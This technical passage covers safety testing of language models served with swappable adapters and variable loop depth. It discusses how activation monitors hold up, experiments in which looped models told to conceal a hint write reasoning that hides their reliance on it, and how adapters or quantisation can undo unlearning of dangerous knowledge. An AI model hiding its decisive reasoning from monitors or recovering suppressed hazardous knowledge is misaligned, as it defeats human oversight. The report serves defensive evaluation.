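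Zhao and colleagues report a more reassuring result with Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's state with the average states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

score = average over all layers of [similarity to harmful average − similarity to harmless average]

Zhao and colleagues' monitor, which averages a score over layers, caught 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had answered, compared with 45.5% for Llama Guard 3, but it did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3 on Qwen2. When they tested it on models trained to comply with harmful requests, its average score for harmful prompts hardly changed. That suggests averaging over layers may be more robust than probing one layer, but individual prompts can cross the threshold even if the average score stays the same. If Zhao and colleagues recalculated the reference averages for each fine-tuned model, the result also wouldn't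 show that a monitor set up for the original model would keep working. An early exit would remove some layers from the average, so the original threshold might no longer fit.

New kinds of prompts alone can also make a detector less accurate. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for each of two models to predict, from the model's state after the first generated token, whether the full answer would be harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's F1 score was between 64 and 79 in the main tests. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on four others, its average F1 score was between 42 and 59, although the language model had not changed. A task adapter usually comes with new kinds of prompts, so an operator may wrongly blame the adapter for a failure the prompts caused.

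### Written reasoning in looped models

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check it for problems. This works only if the written reasoning includes what decided the answer. A recurrent-depth model can do more of its computation by looping through its layers more times, without writing that computation down. Concern about this grew after OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and some observers speculated that Astra has a looped design.

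Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the two Ouro Thinking models with four, six and eight loops. On five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the reasoning admitted relying on it. On the other three, the prompt included a condition that should affect the answer. The score allows for questions that the model could have answered without help:

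score = share of correct answers that the monitor flags / share of correct answers that the hint must explain

If a model gets 80% right with the hint and 40% without it, the hint must explain at least half of the correct answers. A monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The score can't exceed 1.

When the prompt told Ouro-1.4B-Thinking to conceal the hint, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed little change. The reasoning did not become shorter overall, so length doesn't explain the drop. In one logic example, the four-loop reasoning referred to the guess or its content 22 times, while the eight-loop reasoning gave the same answer without acknowledging the guess.

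The fall on logic questions is large, but that task had only 50 questions, and the score counted only those where the hint helped at all three depths. Eight loops is also twice the number used in training. Accuracy held up on most tasks, but this is a weak check on reasoning because a model with the correct answer in its prompt can copy it.

Operators who want to save computation would run fewer loops, but the results at six and eight loops don't show that fewer loops make reasoning easier to monitor. Wang and colleagues did not test the model at two loops because it repeated itself too often on hard tasks.

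Looping a model's layers does not by itself seem to make its reasoning harder to monitor. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which applies its 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% when told to conceal the hint, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. The models also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and colleagues, which reports that monitoring was less robust for recurrent models in one setting.

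None of these tests involved a task adapter, but some adapters would defeat this kind of monitoring. For example, the adapters that taught Qwen models to answer with a single letter would leave a monitor with no reasoning to check.

### Knowledge removed by unlearning

Developers sometimes use further training, called unlearning, to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. If refusals then fail, the model should have nothing useful to reveal. However, unlearning may suppress the knowledge without erasing it. Researchers have reported that the knowledge can return after fine-tuning on harmless or unrelated data, and after quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. How much returns depends on the unlearning method.

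Compression that rounds a model's weights can undo unlearning. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.304 to 0.291, both values round to 0.3 at one decimal place. When most of the changes are this small, compressing the unlearned model gives almost the same result as compressing the original.

The fine-tuning results apply fairly directly to adapters. If unlearning adds U to a weight matrix, attaching an adapter gives:

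W + U + s·BA

An adapter that cancels the part of U that blocks the knowledge would bring that knowledge back, even if the adapter's training data never mentioned the subject. If the developer delivered the unlearning as an adapter, detaching that adapter would restore the original knowledge completely.

The effect of skipping layers is harder to predict. Skipping a layer that unlearning changed removes that change along with everything else the layer does. The knowledge might return if other layers hold it, or the model might become too damaged to use it. Refusal tests can't distinguish these outcomes, because a model can regain the knowledge and still refuse to share it.

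## Testing a model whose adapters and depth are chosen when it is served

A test of the backbone at full depth covers only one of the ways an operator may run it. What needs testing is the whole configuration that answers a request:

configuration = backbone + adapters and their scales + depth rule + prompt template

Experiments have shown that adapters and depth can each change refusals, and that they interact. Adding a last-loop safety adapter to Ouro-1.4B and halving its loops raised over-refusal by far more than the sum of their separate effects. Testing the parts one at a time and adding up the results is therefore unsafe.

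The depth rule might be a fixed number of loops, a confidence threshold or a trained router. If the rule ranks tokens across a whole batch, as GateSkip does, the test also has to use batches as large as those in real traffic.

Server settings can change a configuration without changing any file. For example, some models split their feed-forward networks into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. Adapters for these models come in two layouts, and vLLM has a mode that serves both. In this mode, the operator declares each adapter's layout, and the server doesn't check the declaration against the file. If the declaration is wrong, the adapter loads without an error, but its weights go in the wrong places and the model outputs garbage. Running the adapter in a separate research script would miss this problem, so test prompts should go through the same server, with the same settings,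 as users' requests.

### Counting the configurations

Suppose an operator has 20 adapters and four depths, and uses at most one adapter per request. Counting the option of no adapter, there are:

21 × 4 = 84 configurations

On a vLLM server, which allows one adapter per prompt, that is the full count unless the operator merges adapters beforehand. Twenty adapters can form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, which adds 760 configurations at four depths. If any combination is possible, the number of non-empty sets is:

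2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

Twenty adapters that can each be on or off give 2²⁰ − 1 combinations with at least one on, or about 1 million. Four depths raise that to about 4.2 million. If each adapter can instead be off, at half strength or at full strength, there are 3²⁰ − 1 combinations, or about 3.5 billion, before counting depths.

Twenty is a realistic number of adapters. A sample configuration from Anyscale, which sells a platform for serving models, allows 32 adapters on each copy of the model. With the 460 prompts that Azizi and colleagues used, testing 84 configurations requires generating 38,640 answers. Testing every combination of the 20 adapters at four depths would require 1.9 billion.

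### Permitting a fixed list

The practical solution is for the operator to list the permitted configurations, test those, and have the server reject all others. The server should also return an error if a listed adapter is missing, because falling back to the backbone alone would silently remove any safety training stored in the adapter.

vLLM's default settings suit this approach. The operator names the adapters when starting the server, and nobody can load others later unless the operator has set a variable that allows it. The list should identify each adapter by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, because both vLLM and PEFT can replace an adapter's weights and keep its name. vLLM's documentation describes such replacement as common in reinforcement learning, where a training process keeps updating an adapter that is already in use. No test result stays current for long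 in that arrangement, so users should get a frozen copy.

Before any safety test, an operator can reject faulty adapters with the two cheap checks from *Audit Before You Merge*, on the base model and the size of the update. The paper measures the size across all layers and requires:

√(sum over layers of ‖s·BA‖²) > 1.0

One check measures the size of an adapter's update, and the other tests whether the adapter was made for the right version of the model. One public "code" adapter scored 0.02 on the first check and did practically nothing, while four sound ones scored between 1.07 and 16.62. Two of four candidate adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had updates of acceptable size but came from earlier versions of the model. Neither check measures safety. According to the paper, an adapter with a large update can pass both and still contain a jailbreak.

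If the list is still too long for full tests, the operator can start with the most used configurations and the extremes (the lowest depth, the largest scales and the most adapters at once). Testing the extremes finds some problems quickly, but it can't show that the settings in between are safe. For example, one fine-tuned version of Ouro-1.4B showed severe over-refusal at two loops but almost none at one or four, so any depth that users will get needs its own test.

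A new version of an adapter also needs a new test, even if the developer used the same data and training recipe, because Fraser and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change harmful compliance. If the operator serves adapters only one at a time, at four depths, replacing one adapter means retesting four configurations. If the operator also permits every pair, it means retesting 80 configurations. A new backbone or prompt template invalidates the results for every configuration that uses it.

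### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a configuration gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful prompts. If its true rate of harmful compliance is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

When a large test produces no harmful answers, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. After 300 prompts, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer. At a rate of 1%, a service that received a million harmful requests could help with 10,000 of them.

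Independent trials are hard to get. Sixty requests in five wordings each are not 300 independent trials, and neither are 300 runs of the same request. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. A clean result on plain requests puts no limit on how often a model complies with jailbreaks. FlexiDepth, for example, complied with the two at very different rates.

Testing many configurations weakens the guarantee further. A configuration that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-prompt test without giving one. If all 84 configurations had that rate, about four would probably pass. To be 95% confident about all 84 limits at once, the operator can divide the permitted error of 0.05 by 84. This raises the limit for a configuration with no harmful answers on 300 prompts from 1% to about 2.4%. Getting the limit back to 1% takes 739 prompts per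 configuration.

Comparisons with the original model are also uncertain. If both versions help with 12 of 300 harmful requests, their measured rates are equal, but the 95% interval for the difference, treating the two runs as independent, is about 3 percentage points either way, so the altered model could still be about 3 points worse. An operator should therefore decide before testing how large a rise is acceptable, then use enough prompts to rule out a larger one.

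Using the same prompts for both versions lets the tester focus on the prompts where the outcome changed, which can't be identified from each version's total of harmful answers. Suppose 12 answers went from safe to harmful and 2 went the other way. If the change to the model made no difference, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time.

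### What to report

A useful report gives harmful compliance, over-refusal, task accuracy and the share of coherent answers for each configuration, with the number of prompts behind each figure. It should give harmful compliance and over-refusal both with and without the filter for broken text. In Azizi and colleagues' tests of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, going from four loops to one reduced the refusal gap by 0.863 before filtering and by 0.694 after it. At one loop, the filter left only 98 of 260 harmful prompts and 75 of 200 harmless ones. Even if none of those 98 answers had been harmful, the true rate of harmful compliance could have been as high as 3%.

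Testers should measure task accuracy with the same decoding settings they use for the safety tests, as in that study. Otherwise a configuration might appear to keep its ability but lose its refusals only because the settings differed.

For a model with adjustable depth, the report should show these measures at every permitted depth. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's harmful compliance was 20.5% at two loops, 5.4% at three and 3.8% at full depth. The difference between three loops and full depth is about four answers, which could be chance. Running three loops saves a quarter of the computation, and the model solved 79.2% of the GSM8K problems at that depth, compared with 77.5% at full depth. An operator with results for every depth might reasonably rule out two loops and test three more thoroughly. Results for only the shallowest and deepest settings would not reveal that option.

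An average over configurations can hide a serious failure. If 83 configurations help with 2% of harmful requests and one helps with 60%, the average is 2.7%. Evaluators should therefore also report the worst result and the configuration that produced it.

### What platforms check

Apple has let app developers attach their own adapters to its on-device language model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* advises them to run a standard evaluation on each adapter for each version of the system model. Its only safety advice is "Be sure to also evaluate your adapter for AI safety," with no test or pass mark specified. Developers need Apple's permission to release an app with an adapter, but the guide lists no safety condition for getting that permission.

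Apple's technical checks are stricter. Each adapter works with only one version of the system model, which guards against the mismatches common among public adapters. An app that supports several versions of the operating system therefore needs several adapters, each with its own safety test. According to *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference*, a third-party guide, the loading errors cover missing compatible versions, invalid names and invalid files, so an adapter that weakens refusals can load without triggering any of them.

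Apple has ended support for adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. The current toolkit is the last and doesn't work with that version.

vLLM leaves safety testing to the operator. Its warnings about loading adapters at runtime, and about downloading them from remote repositories, concern who can change the server. A success message after loading means that the server found the file and could load it. Operators can also record an adapter's base model when they start the server, mainly so that the model list displays it. The older format for naming adapters leaves that field empty.

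According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted service, the company assesses each finished model's behaviour in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm instructions and illicit advice. It blocks a model that fails more examples in any category than that category's threshold allows, and customers can see which categories failed. Customers can also use checkpoints saved after each of the last three passes through the training data, but it is unclear from the guide whether OpenAI assesses those separately. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations.

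OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes another safeguard for GPT-5 and later models, one that doesn't depend on the tuned model's refusals. It classifies incoming requests by risk and can cut off customers who repeatedly send dangerous ones.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4-era models, describes a service that screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, then holds simulated conversations with the tuned model to look for the same kinds of harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. The service keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable, so customers can't tell from its records whether a new version came closer to failing than the last one.

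A pass may not be repeatable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that a dataset produced a model that passed, then later produced one that failed with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. One user's report can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to record the date of a test and the version of the checks.

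These hosted checks will also matter less, at least at OpenAI. Its fine-tuning platform is already closed to new users, and existing customers can start new tuning jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Customers who then move to open models will have to arrange the safety tests themselves.

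Microsoft offers a safety evaluation in which the customer supplies the address of a running application. One model sends it adversarial requests and another labels the results. Because this tests the application as served, it covers the adapter, the template and any depth rule, provided the test traffic gets the same settings as real users.

Even when a model is tested, the full results may not be published. Azizi and colleagues write that safety evaluations report one number per model, but Ouro's developers published harmfulness scores for one to eight loops. For tuned models, OpenAI gives the results to the customer and Microsoft keeps a verdict, so neither process by itself gives the model's eventual users any test results.

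### The cost of testing

Operators use adapters and shallow depths to save money, and testing every configuration could use up the saving. Permitting only a fixed list of configurations removes much of this risk. If an operator permits two depths and at most one of 20 adapters at a time, there are 42 configurations. Testing each with 460 prompts produces 19,320 answers. At 250 tokens per answer, a server that generated 32 answers at once and took 30 milliseconds for each step would finish in about 75 minutes. Adding an adapter would then require only 920 more answers.

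This estimate leaves out the judge model and any human review of its labels. A larger backbone would take longer, as would a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. Automated jailbreak attacks, which may need hundreds of optimisation steps per request, can take far longer than a fixed set of prompts, so an operator may have to run them only on the most used configurations.

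Short screening tests reduce the amount of testing further by rejecting badly damaged configurations early, but a configuration that passes still needs a full test. With 100 independent prompts, a configuration that helps with 5% of harmful requests will give at least one harmful answer 99.4% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is only 63%, so the screen would miss the problem about 37% of the time.

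The objection is harder to answer for a host whose customers upload their own adapters and want to combine them freely. The host can't list every combination in advance, but it can test each adapter on upload, much as OpenAI and Microsoft test each tuned model, and refuse untested combinations. Customers lose some flexibility, and the host has to run new tests only when a customer uploads an adapter or asks for a new combination.
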